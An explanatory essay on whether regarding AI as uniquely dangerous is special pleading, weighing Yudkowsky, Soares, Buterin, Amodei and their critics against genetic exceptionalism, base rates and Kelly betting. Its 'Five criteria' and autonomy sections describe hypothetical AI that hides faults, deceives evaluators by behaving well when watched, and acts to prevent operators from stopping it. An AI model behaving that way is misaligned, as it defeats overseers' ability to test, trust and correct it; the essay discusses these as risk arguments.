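# Is Treating AI as Uniquely Dangerous Special Pleading?

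## Technology optimists who make an exception for AI

Many people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity are enthusiastic about almost every other technology. Their view, called the AI exception, is that AI warrants a fear or restraint that they reject for nearly all other technologies. They point to properties that they think set AI apart. Critics call the view exceptionalism, and some regard it as special pleading, which means exempting a favoured case from one's own rule without showing a relevant difference.

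Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold an unusually stark version of this view. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe themselves as much more optimistic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, neuroengineering, nanotechnology, pharmaceuticals and several other fields. They are also somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war and worst-case climate change. But they call smarter-than-human AI "a special case", writing that other technologies don't think for themselves, plot to escape or build still more powerful technology. A footnote explains that "optimistic" here compares their estimate of each technology with the average person's and doesn't describe their temperament.

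On another page, *Are you anti-technology?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reason, which they call scope. They accept that customers who understand a dangerous invention may gamble their own lives on it, and that even some harm to bystanders can be worth accepting. London's coal smoke damaged a great many lungs, but they still think the world is better off for having industrialised. They object to gambling the entire human species, especially when the field is immature and the odds are bad. This is compatible with their earlier reason, but machines that plot and escape would explain why AI might go wrong in a new way, while scope explains why nobody should run the risk. Scope also works as a general rule, since it would count equally against any other invention that put everyone's life at stake.

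Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, holds a milder version. In 2023 he published an essay called "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Discussing the essay in 2024 with Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Buterin stressed how much technology has improved human life. He said that the rise in life expectancy over a century was far larger than even the dips during the big wars. But he thought AI was fundamentally different, and put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8 or 9 per cent.

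"Optimist" can also mean someone who expects a technology to be powerful, whether or not it does good. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls himself a technology optimist in *Import AI 431* (2025) and describes watching AI with something close to dread. He means that he expects the technology to work, to go very far and perhaps to arrive soon, which is compatible with fearing it. The position that needs explaining is that of Buterin, Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect most technologies to do good but doubt that AI will.

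### Models, agents, superintelligence and misalignment

An AI model is a large collection of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an answer. Developers choose a general architecture, a body of data and a training procedure, and the procedure, rather than a person, adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares the process to growing a plant. The gardener provides water, light and a trellis but does not decide the plant's exact shape.

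An AI agent is a system that takes in information, makes plans and acts towards a goal. Today it is usually a model with some software around it. Western University's *We the Doomers* (2026) similarly describes the kind of agent that worries technical researchers. A model that drafts an email when asked is a tool, but the same model works as an agent when it has an inbox, a browser and an instruction to arrange a conference.

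Most advocates fear superintelligence, which is hypothetical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a definition that the website AI Myths reproduces, uses the word for intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general domains. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, sets a wider test in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), under which a system must be able to rapidly learn to do far better than an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks. He excludes tasks at which people are already near the ceiling, such as noughts and crosses. He insists that today's chatbots do not fit this description.

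An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. In cases of misuse, the system instead does what a malicious person wants. A superintelligence that perfectly obeyed a doomsday cult would be very dangerous despite being well aligned with its user.

### Five criteria

The advocates' reasons for singling out AI come down to five:

1. Agency: AI acts on its own towards goals.
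2. Concealment: AI may hide its faults or resist correction.
3. Acceleration: AI can help build more powerful technology, including better AI.
4. Finality: a failure of AI could be the last one, with no chance to try again.
5. Opacity: the makers of AI do not understand it well or foresee what it will be able to do.

Buterin asks whether AI is the next big tool or "the alternative to man". He conceded in 2024 that AI had so far been a tool, and based his case on the trend of machines matching one supposedly unique human trait after another. His agency criterion is therefore a forecast. *AGI isn't just a technology*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person at nearly all intellectual tasks), supports that forecast by arguing that people want agents because agents get things done. It adds that systems plan better when they can set their own sub-goals, since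 they can then reason backwards from the desired result and split a hard problem into parts. If this is right, showing that a current product is only a tool does little to answer Buterin's question, because its makers have good reason to turn it into an agent.

Amodei argues that training could give an AI system an ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power, which ordinary software never develops. This would be hard to test for, because a deceptive system may behave well in the test. He compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. In April 2025 he wrote that nobody yet had solid evidence of such behaviour in truly real-world settings, and he had some sympathy with readers who found the theoretical argument laughable. Yudkowsky argues the point more strongly in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where "ASI" stands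 for artificial superintelligence. He says lending a man ten dollars does not show whether he would steal a billion, since a clever thief would repay the ten. Similarly, good behaviour from an AI system that is too weak to do serious harm, or that knows people are watching, is poor evidence that it can be trusted.

The argument from acceleration has the longest history. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which sets out to rebut it, traces it to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Its successors would be better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Nielsen worries more broadly that superintelligence would speed up science as a whole, and with it the discovery of what he calls "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap instructions that a small group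 with ordinary schooling could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. He admits that science has bottlenecks besides intelligence, such as observations that take a long time, but he expects superintelligence to clear many of them.

Buterin adds that if AI progress feeds on itself strongly enough, a small early lead could become control over everyone else, and competitors could no longer keep one another in check. If two developers both grow exponentially at the same rate, a leader who starts 10 per cent ahead stays 10 per cent ahead. But suppose each developer's capability $x$ grows at a rate proportional to its square, so that $dx/dt = kx^2$ and $x(t) = x_0/(1 - kx_0t)$. By the time the follower has grown fivefold, the leader is 83 per cent ahead, and by the time the follower has grown tenfold, the leader is eleven times as capable. Whether AI progress has anything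 like this shape is an empirical question.

Yudkowsky uses space probes to illustrate finality. In November 1982 NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna at the orbiter, and nobody could reach the lander again. Engineers had foreseen the need for repairs, but the mistake destroyed the means of making them. Yudkowsky grants that wars and start-up companies also allow only one try from the point of view of the people in them. But he argues that humanity can build another probe after losing one, and could not similarly recover from losing control of a superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander also argues from ruin, a loss after which no further attempt is possible. Some readers replied beneath the essay that they had never denied there would be a first critical try. They dispute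 how much experiments on weaker systems can teach beforehand, which is a question of degree that cannot be settled by the Viking example.

Opacity is Amodei's main theme. He writes that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that developers do not understand how their own creations work, which he calls "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Yudkowsky and Soares likewise maintain, in *Resources for Chapter 2* of their supplement, that AI breaks assumptions people usually make about human inventions. But Yudkowsky's own essay contains a precedent. Before the twentieth century, metallurgists mixed, heated and cooled their alloys by recipe and could not predict the resulting crystal structure. On that comparison, people have long made things they did not understand, and opacity alone does not make AI special. It becomes alarming when combined with the other criteria,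 because an AI, unlike an alloy, might conceal its failures.

### Three things "exceptional" can mean

Someone who calls AI exceptional may mean that it differs in kind from other technologies, that it is more dangerous, or that governments should treat it differently. Advocates often hold all three views, and it is easy to move from one to another, but any of them could be true without the others.

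Nielsen comes close to holding only the claim about danger. He draws on the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that technological power is in itself ambivalent and that "its danger is intrinsic". On this view, the threat comes from science and technology in general, and superintelligence makes it urgent by bringing it sooner. Nielsen thinks a superintelligence might itself turn on people, but he considers the amount of power it gives its user or itself more important. He says he would probably leave the whole problem to later generations if superintelligence were not approaching.

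The reverse view, that AI is different in kind but no more dangerous, is just as coherent. Amodei notes that the law in some places requires lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, which rules out a model whose workings nobody can explain. AI does differ from conventional software here, but the result is only that a bank doesn't use it. A person could also accept that AI systems are a new sort of agent and expect them to be pleasant companions.

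Believing that AI is very dangerous also doesn't commit someone to a particular policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to halt the race to superintelligence. Amodei, who shares several of their premises, asked in 2025 for light-touch rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and thought it too early to mandate inspections of a model's inner workings. He also wanted controls on chip exports to China, a heavier measure, but he had long supported those for geopolitical reasons. Buterin fears that an organisation strong enough to contain AI could become an inescapable tyranny. Wiblin puts the risk at around 10 per cent, which he calls almost the most inconvenient figure possible. He would speed AI up if the risk were one in a thousand and call the present course crazy if it were one in two, but he finds it unclear what to do in between.

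One can also want separate rules for AI without thinking it strange or especially dangerous. Aircraft and medicines have their own regulators, largely because overseeing them takes specialist knowledge. A course page from Aalborg University links the two questions more closely, saying that Denmark can adapt its existing rules if AI is normal but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional. That is a reasonable presumption, though existing rules can become inadequate for a normal technology or be adequate for an exceptional one. In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, Konstantine Arkoudas attacks what he calls the exceptionalism argument for AI regulation by pointing out that the law forbids killing people with knives but doesn't restrict making knives. His objection is to a claim about governance, so even if he is right, AI could still be the most dangerous technology there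 is.

### The charge

Critics make the charge of special pleading in two forms. Some say the criteria fit too much, because people, companies and many older inventions also pursue goals, hide their faults or help to create more powerful things, and the advocates do not fear those in the same way. The economist Robin Hanson is the main critic of this kind. Others say the criteria would identify something alarming but do not fit AI as it exists or is likely to exist. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues along these lines, as do the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that places AI alongside electricity and the internet. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) offers that picture as an alternative to the "exceptionalism" of people who expect superintelligence.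 Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, calls AI "a technology like any other". Both complaints can be true of the same criterion if its weak reading fits many things and its strong reading fits few or none yet.

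## Special pleading and justified exceptions

Special pleading is a double standard in which someone makes an exception without a relevant difference to justify it. A manager who disciplines her staff for lateness but excuses herself because she isn't a morning person is engaging in special pleading, unless she would accept the same excuse from them.

Some books also use "special pleading" for any argument that gives only the reasons on one side. In *One-sided arguments*, Jan Albert van Laar tries to work out when that is a fallacy, and looks for a rule of discussion that such arguments break. An essay that lists only the dangers of AI may be one-sided without exempting AI from any standard. Critics of the AI exception usually use the term to mean a double standard.

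The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes formal fallacies, which can be recognised by their invalid logical form, from informal fallacies. Special pleading is an informal fallacy. "Nobody may cut people with knives, except surgeons" has the same form as "every technology deserves a welcome, except AI", and judging whether either exception is fair requires some knowledge of surgery and AI.

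The opposite mistake to special pleading is the fallacy of accident, in which someone applies a general rule to a case whose circumstances make the rule inapplicable. *Informal Fallacies*, a textbook chapter from Oklahoma State University, uses the standard example of arguing that surgeons are criminals because they cut people with knives, which is a crime. The exception for surgeons is fair because the patient consents, the cut is meant to heal, and the surgeon is trained to make it. These conditions also justify an exception for dentists, but not for a surgeon who operates on someone who refused.

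Special pleading normally exempts something a person favours from a harsh rule. People who argue that AI is uniquely dangerous instead accept a generous rule, roughly that new technology does more good than harm and should go ahead, but don't apply it to AI. If the charge of special pleading is right, they are favouring their own conclusion.

### A test for exceptions

The surgeon's case suggests five requirements for a justified exception. For AI they are:

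1. One can state the criterion without naming AI.
2. The advocate applies it to every case.
3. AI meets it.
4. It bears on the harm feared.
5. The advocate accepts its verdict on things he or she likes.

The criterion "built from trained neural networks" avoids the word "AI" but is little more than another name for it. "Uses a great deal of electricity" is a general criterion that AI meets, but it doesn't explain why AI might kill everyone. An advocate can also apply a criterion to every case without accepting the results. For example, they could go honestly through a list of technologies, find that gene editing meets the criterion, and then add a clause to exempt it. That clause would be special pleading even if the original criterion was sound.

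An exception can therefore fail in different ways. Advocates have a double standard if they apply a criterion only to AI or waive it for something they favour. If AI doesn't meet the criterion, they have made a factual mistake, like someone who lets a stranger operate because they mistakenly believe he is a surgeon. That can be just as disastrous, but it isn't hypocrisy, and evidence about AI can correct it.

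### Weak and strong readings

Critics complain that a criterion is too broad and that it doesn't fit AI. A critic who makes both complaints about the same reading of the criterion contradicts himself, because calling it too broad means accepting that AI meets it.

They can both be right if the advocate slides between two readings. Consider this argument:

- AI is autonomous.
- Autonomous machines warrant a fear that other machines do not.
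- Therefore AI warrants that fear.

The first premise is easy to defend if "autonomous" means working without a human operator, and the second if it means pursuing one's own aims against the people in charge. The argument is valid only if the word means the same thing throughout, but either meaning makes one of the premises much harder to defend.

"Autonomous" can mean many things between these two extremes. A thermostat is autonomous in the weakest sense, because it measures the temperature and switches the boiler on without anyone present. A stronger sense requires a machine to override a person's instruction. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Ryan Calo, 2015) gives an example that meets even this requirement. NASA's Mars rover has self-directed modes and won't necessarily follow a suggestion to drive off a cliff. But NASA wants it to refuse, so the rover is still doing what its makers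 intended.

Further up the scale, engineers give a machine a goal and leave it to find a method. Calo describes a robotic butler that appeared to try several ways of separating an Oreo, and a program that reportedly produced a patentable toothbrush improvement for Gillette. Systems that set their own intermediate goals rank higher, such as an agent that decides to book a conference venue before inviting the speakers. A misaligned system ranks higher still, and a system that works out how its operators might stop it and acts to prevent them ranks highest.

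The advocates' distinctive fear is of an AI that plots against its owner, which goes well beyond one that behaves unexpectedly. A robot that finds a surprising method can hurt someone, but its owner can normally switch it off afterwards. Calo avoids the word "autonomy" partly because it suggests that the robot has decided to act, and he saw nothing like intent in the robots of 2015. He prefers "emergence", by which he means useful behaviour that nobody predicted. In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), a reply to Calo, Jack Balkin also found that word more helpful, "at least at this point in history". Few people would infer from a robot's new way of splitting a biscuit that it might plot against its owner. Using separate words for unpredicted behaviour and intent makes it easier to notice when an argument moves from one to the other.

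An advocate can also connect the two readings openly by arguing that AI meets the weak one now and will meet the strong one later, as Buterin does in his argument from the trend. This is a legitimate way to argue, but it requires evidence that a machine on one step is likely to reach the next. Thermostats, for example, have existed for well over a century and show no sign of reaching the next one. The advocate would have to explain why AI is different, and that explanation would also have to pass the five-part test.

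### The reply from combination

Advocates have a good answer to the complaint that their criteria are too broad. Several common properties can together pick out very few things. Calo, for example, defines a robot as something that senses the world, processes what it senses, and acts on the world. A laptop with a camera senses and does some processing, but it does not act in his sense of changing its surroundings directly. A remote-control car with a camera senses and acts, but the person holding the controls does the processing. Calo's definition excludes both because it requires all three properties.

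The table below applies the same idea to danger. The examples and entries are invented for illustration.

| Technology | Acts with nobody present | Hard to recall once released | Makers cannot explain how it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Computer worm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Printed pamphlet | No | Yes | No |
| Folk remedy that works | No | No | Yes |
| Self-spreading animal vaccine, bred by trial and error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
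| Superintelligence, as advocates describe it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of the three properties applies to at least half of the technologies, but only the vaccine and the superintelligence have all three. Anyone can find a unique combination for almost anything after the fact, so it matters whether this one bears on the harm. Adding "invented after 1950", for example, would narrow the list further without making anything on it more dangerous. The three properties together do bear on the harm, because when a machine has them all, its makers may fail to foresee an error, nobody may be there to see it happen, and nobody may be able to undo it.

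The vaccine poses a problem for an advocate who is enthusiastic about genetic engineering. He can accept that such a vaccine calls for similar caution, which keeps his criterion fair but means it no longer singles out AI. Or he can add a further property that the vaccine lacks, such as the ability to plan. Adding it is legitimate if planning increases the danger, but it is special pleading if his only reason is to exempt the vaccine.

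Adding properties to a combination also makes AI less likely to meet it. Suppose that one technology in three has each of five properties, and that the properties are independent. Only one technology in 243 will have all five, which helps the advocate answer the complaint about breadth. But if he is 80 per cent confident that AI will have each property, and those judgements are also independent, he should be only about 33 per cent confident ($0.8^5$) that it will have all five. The properties are probably linked, since a system that plans well is likely to be better at hiding its faults, and such a link would raise the figure. Still, each property he adds is one more that someone must show AI will have, though less needs to be shown if a few of the properties would be dangerous enough without the rest.

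### Genetic information

Bioethicists had a similar dispute in the 1990s. Genetic tests were about to become much more common, and American insurers argued that they should be free to treat a genetic predisposition like an existing disease. Many people wanted special protection for genetic information, and a task force under the bioethicist Thomas Murray tried to show how it differed from other health information. "We failed," Murray writes in *Is Genetic Exceptionalism Past Its Sell-By Date?*, published two decades after his 1997 essay on the subject. None of the arguments had convinced the group. Murray coined the term "genetic exceptionalism" for the view that genetic information is special, which he rejected.

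The legal scholar Koichi Setoyama (2002), in *遺伝子情報異質論の批判的検討* ("A Critical Examination of Genetic Exceptionalism"), goes through the 1997 essay in detail. Murray found three main arguments for the exception and answered each with counterexamples:

- Genetic information predicts future illness, but so does high cholesterol, or a positive test for HIV or hepatitis B in someone who still feels well.
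- It matters to relatives, but so does a case of tuberculosis in the household, or heart disease in the person whose wages support the family.
- It invites discrimination, but insurers already discriminated on any medical fact that predicted a claim.

None of these criteria mentions genes, so they meet the requirement of generality. They fail when applied to every case, because they also cover cholesterol readings, for which their supporters were not asking for special protection. The argument from prediction also has a weak and a strong reading. If "predicts" means that a test result changes the estimated odds of illness, the argument covers cholesterol. If it means that the result more or less settles whether someone will become ill, the argument fits Huntington's disease, which a single faulty gene causes, but not most genetic information. For example, some women who carry a harmful BRCA1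 mutation never develop breast cancer. Murray could therefore make both complaints about prediction without contradicting himself.

He also thought the distinction was irrelevant to the harm people feared, which was losing access to medical care. A patient needs treatment just as much whether the illness comes from a gene, an accident or some other bad luck. He attributed much of the distinction to the public's sense that genes were special. *The law of genetic privacy* quotes him as writing that genetic information is special "because we are inclined to treat it as mysterious".

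*Genetic Information and Health Insurance* (1993), the report of Murray's Task Force on Genetic Information and Insurance, nevertheless recommended that no information about a person's health, genetic or otherwise, should be grounds for denying health coverage. Rather than let insurers use genetic tests, the task force extended the protection to all health information. An advocate of the AI exception could respond in the same way. If a criterion for fearing AI also fits another technology, the advocate can fear that technology too. Showing only that the two are alike gives the advocate no reason to fear AI less.

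Setoyama thinks Murray's reply about relatives missed the point. Tuberculosis matters to a family because they may catch it, and a parent's heart disease matters because they may lose an income. A genetic test matters because it can reveal something about the relatives' own bodies, perhaps without their knowledge or consent. Murray's counterexamples addressed a weaker reading, that the information is important to the family, and largely left this stronger one unanswered. Critics of an exception can switch between readings too, so Hanson and other critics of the AI exception have to make sure that their counterexamples meet the criterion in the sense its advocates intend.

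The argument from combination was also made in this dispute. Murray's retrospective discusses an article by Garrison and colleagues, who argued that genomic tests share features with other tests but combine them distinctively. *Contextual Exceptionalism After Death* compares a genetic test for inherited heart disease with an HIV test. Both can predict illness, but only the genetic test may turn up findings nobody was looking for, and only the HIV test is likely to bring stigma from sexual partners. Murray was content to say that genetic information is like other information in some ways and unlike it in others. According to Setoyama, even in 1997 he accepted a weaker exceptionalism, under which information can deserve extra privacy because it is more sensitive than most, even if it is not unique.

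Lawmakers largely went ahead with the exception. Most American states had restricted genetic discrimination in insurance by the time Setoyama wrote, and many European laws still distinguish sharply between genetic and other information. That distinction is getting harder to make. *Personalized health predictions challenge existing insurance frameworks* gives the example of forecasting when Huntington's disease will begin, which may combine the mutation with brain scans, blood markers and a doctor's assessment. It is unclear whether such a forecast counts as genetic information.

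### Exceptional technologies in law

Calo asked whether robots were exceptional enough to deserve their own legal field, and he considered both weak and strong definitions of "exceptional". On a very weak definition, a technology is exceptional if people see a need for new laws about it. Robots already met that definition, because dozens of American states had passed such laws. The strong definition came from early internet enthusiasts, who held that the internet was a separate sovereign that no existing legal system could govern. The judge Frank Easterbrook took the opposite view and compared internet law to "the law of the horse". Many legal cases involve horses, but he thought a course collecting them would teach students nothing general.

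Calo settled on a moderate definition, under which a technology is exceptional if bringing it into the mainstream requires systematic change to laws or legal institutions to preserve or, if necessary, replace an existing balance of values. The definition doesn't mention robots, and he applied it to other technologies. He argued that railways helped make negligence a central idea in accident law. The smallpox vaccine helped build the modern administrative state, and radio led to a new federal commission. He accepted all of these as candidates, so there is no sign of a double standard, but this also means that a technology can be exceptional without being unique.

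Calo's answer to whether robots meet the definition was partly a forecast. Courts often ask whether a defendant could have foreseen an injury, and he expected that question to become difficult to answer when people buy machines because they solve problems in unexpected ways. He suggested that judges might have to rely less on foreseeability, and that governments might need a new agency. His argument did not depend on superintelligence. He doubted that AI would approach human intelligence in the foreseeable future, and limited himself to machines that companies could soon sell.

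Calo's definition therefore bears on his worry that the law would stop working properly, but it is of little use to someone who fears extinction. Railways meet the definition without threatening human survival. An advocate who cited Calo's conclusion that robots are exceptional as evidence that AI is uniquely dangerous would be making the same kind of shift in meaning as with "autonomous".

Balkin objected to a different part of Calo's method, the idea that a technology has "essential qualities" from which its legal problems follow. Someone describing the internet in 1991 might have picked out how freely it crossed borders and how it kept people anonymous. By 1999 it was clear that states could control some of the traffic and that users were less anonymous than they had seemed. Balkin thinks Calo's own list of the internet's qualities benefits from more than two decades of hindsight. Calo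 also stresses that robots can cause physical injury, but Balkin argues that this stands out to lawyers largely because earlier courts had limited liability for purely economic losses caused by software. Trading algorithms, for example, can destabilise a whole market without physically injuring anyone.

Balkin concludes that which features of a technology count as central depends on the definition's purpose. This fits the five-part test, which requires a criterion to bear on a particular harm, but it makes the advocates' task harder. They are trying to identify the dangerous features of superintelligence before anyone has built or used one, and Balkin's history of the internet suggests that such lists can go out of date within a decade.

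## Which past technologies AI should be compared with

A forecaster who distrusts lists of dangerous features can instead look at how similar cases turned out. Psychologists call this approach the outside view, as opposed to the inside view, which works from the details of the case at hand. Statisticians call the set of similar cases a reference class.

The outside view does well on everyday plans. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky recounts an experiment in which people described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average they expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply gave an estimate expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. They said they had finished similar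 work one day before the deadline in the past, so they would have predicted better from that experience than from their plans.

It is less clear which past cases AI should be compared with. Every case belongs to many classes, and an estimate of its risk can depend on which class is used. For example, an analyst could estimate a flight's chance of crashing from the record of all aircraft, of the same model or of the same airline. AI is a new technology and a kind of software, but if the advocates are right about where it is heading, it may also be something like a new intelligent species.

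### The record of past alarms

Critics usually put AI in the class of new technologies. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Past alarms about new technology were mostly wrong, or heeding them was costly.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people should discount the alarm about AI.

Pinker supports the first premise with a list of menaces that came to nothing, and Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity suits the second.

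Discounting an alarm means starting from a low probability that it is right and asking for good evidence before raising it. Suppose, for illustration, that one alarm in fifty proves right, and that some feature is twenty times as common among true alarms as among false ones. An alarm with that feature then has a 29 per cent chance of being right. An advocate who accepts the critics' low starting probability needs a feature like this, and the five criteria are attempts to supply one. But nobody can measure how common the criteria are among true alarms about extinction, because there have been none.

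The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, even for ordinary hazards. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) identified 88 cases in the literature that somebody had called false alarms, but only four met its definition of a false positive. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reported that about a third of the 88 involved a real risk and that for another third it was still unclear whether the risk was real. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt to count but objected that the researchers had used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as real.

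Even a perfect count of those 88 cases wouldn't show how often alarms are right, because the researchers began with alarms that people had already dismissed. Other collections have the opposite bias. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, note that in most cases in the agency's reports on early warnings, nobody took preventive action. A fair sample would have to include both kinds of alarm, including forgotten ones.

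Critics can also argue that acting on a warning may do more harm than the danger itself. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, gives the example of the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They felt sure that they were saving the world from weapons proliferation, meltdowns and radioactive waste. Aaronson argues that their certainty was completely misplaced, because by tying the industry up in bureaucracy and driving up its costs, they made the world rely more on fossil fuels and so created the conditions for today's climate catastrophe.

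He adds that if global warming turned out to be the only thing preventing another ice age, the activists would have saved civilisation after all. He concludes that people can see only a short distance ahead, and he declines to endorse any detailed scenario for AI, whether it ends in utopia or in everyone's death.

The nuclear example is also more complicated than it first appears. A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that many activists must have expected oil to run out soon, so they could hardly have foreseen that fossil fuels would be used in place of nuclear power. Deregulated electricity markets, which made reactors hard to finance, may have held nuclear power back more than the protests did. Reactors may also owe some of their good safety record to the strict rules that the protesters demanded. When people act on an alarm and nothing bad happens, it is hard to tell whether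 the alarm was false or their actions prevented the harm, which makes any count of false alarms less reliable.

Aaronson leaves open whether AI belongs with nuclear power. If it stays roughly like the chatbots of 2023, he writes, it will resemble every other technology "from stone tools to computers" in important respects. If it becomes powerful enough to destroy the world, it will at least have been extremely impressive at some earlier point. On this account, the right comparison depends on how capable AI becomes, which we can't learn from the history of other technologies.

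### What survival can show

An event that has never happened can still have a considerable chance of happening. Some critics put the base rate of human extinction at zero because humanity has never gone extinct, and they say that any estimate should begin there. But every driver now on the road has so far avoided a fatal crash, and none of them should conclude that their risk is zero.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used how long humanity has survived to estimate a limit on its extinction rate. If a species faces a constant extinction rate of $\mu$ per year, its chance of surviving for $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. It is probably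 below one in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1% per century, because at that rate humanity would have had only a one in ten chance of surviving this long.

These limits cover natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, including any that nobody has yet discovered. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that they can give no similar guarantee for risks that our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological warfare. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. Under their formula, an extinction rate of about one in 35 a year would give a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long, so even a rate that high is compatible with the record. For superintelligence, which nobody is known to have built, $t$ is zero. The chance of having survived it so far is 100 per cent however dangerous it is, so the record sets no limit on the risk.

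Another difficulty is that only survivors can keep such a record. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years can therefore give a false sense of security. Even if cosmic disasters sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would find that their own planet had escaped.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their own limits. They assumed that early humans had to take a further step, such as developing language, before anyone could study the species' past. When that step could happen by chance at any time, the limits rose by less than a factor of two, however rare the step was. The increase was small because, if extinction were very likely in any given year, the few species that produced scientists would have done so quickly, and those scientists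 would look back on a short history. The distortion is severe only if the step nearly always takes a very long time, which the researchers find implausible. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and rejects the claim that our inability to observe such catastrophes biases estimates from the historical record.

The long record of human survival is therefore good evidence about old dangers, even though survivors compiled it. The record of frightening inventions is much shorter. Suppose humanity has lived through ten inventions that somebody expected to kill everyone. If each had carried a 20 per cent chance of doing so, humanity would have survived all ten about 11 per cent of the time ($0.8^{10}$), so the record is some evidence against a risk that high. But if each had carried a 5 per cent chance, the figure would be about 60 per cent, so the record is very weak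 evidence about risks of that size.

Physicists had better evidence about a similar fear, that the heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create a black hole, or a "strangelet" that would convert ordinary matter into strange matter and destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and the laboratory's report suggested that any such disaster would happen naturally at least a thousand times as often as in accelerators. Tegmark and Bostrom set a limit on the natural rate without relying on Earth's survival. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such disasters happen naturally at most about once in a billion years, which puts the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion. Superintelligence has no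 known natural counterpart that would allow a similar calculation.

### Alexander's rule against staking everything

Scott Alexander replied to Aaronson in March 2023 with the essay *Kelly Bets On Civilization*. He agrees about nuclear power and gives other examples of caution that did harm, including the many reviews of new housing that made rents unaffordable. He also concedes that the opponents of every technology may have a story about why that one is special. So he relies instead on a general rule that people should keep betting on technology, because it is a great bet, but never stake everything on a single bet, even a very good one.

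The rule draws on the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to stake on a favourable bet. Suppose a gambler has a probability $p$ of winning at even odds and stakes a fraction $f$ of her wealth each time. A win multiplies her wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$, so the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

per bet. Setting the derivative to zero gives $f = 2p - 1$. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, she should stake 20 per cent of her wealth. The table shows how she does over ten bets, compared with a gambler who stakes everything each time.

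| After ten bets | Stakes everything | Stakes 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Average wealth, as a multiple of the start | 6.2 | 1.48 |
| Median wealth, as a multiple of the start | 0 | 1.22 |
| Chance of ruin | 99.4% | 0% |

The gambler who stakes everything has a much higher average result ($1.2^{10}$), but all of it comes from the 0.6 per cent chance of winning ten times in a row and ending with 1,024 times the original sum. The Kelly gambler's median result is six wins and four losses, which leaves her 22 per cent richer ($1.2^6 \times 0.8^4$).

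The Kelly stake maximises expected utility only if utility is logarithmic, so that doubling one's wealth is worth the same however rich one already is. Someone who valued every extra pound equally would be right to stake everything each time. Another argument for the Kelly stake, which doesn't depend on anyone's utility, is that over a long enough run of bets, the Kelly gambler will almost certainly end up richer than someone who stakes any other fixed fraction. But that argument applies only to a long run of bets, and Alexander is worried about a bet that could be humanity's last.

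Logarithmic utility also rules out too much if one applies it strictly to human survival. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no prize could justify any chance of ruin, not even the accelerator's one in a trillion. Aaronson's essay takes a less absolute approach. He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions. He says his own might be as high as 0.02, whereas a strict Kelly gambler's would be zero. Alexander's rule is more plausible if it forbids only an appreciable chance of ruin, but then people can disagree about what is appreciable.

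The rule would also forbid research that might release an engineered pandemic capable of killing everyone, even if no AI were involved. This makes it look less tailored to AI, because Alexander did not need to restrict such research to reach his conclusion about AI.

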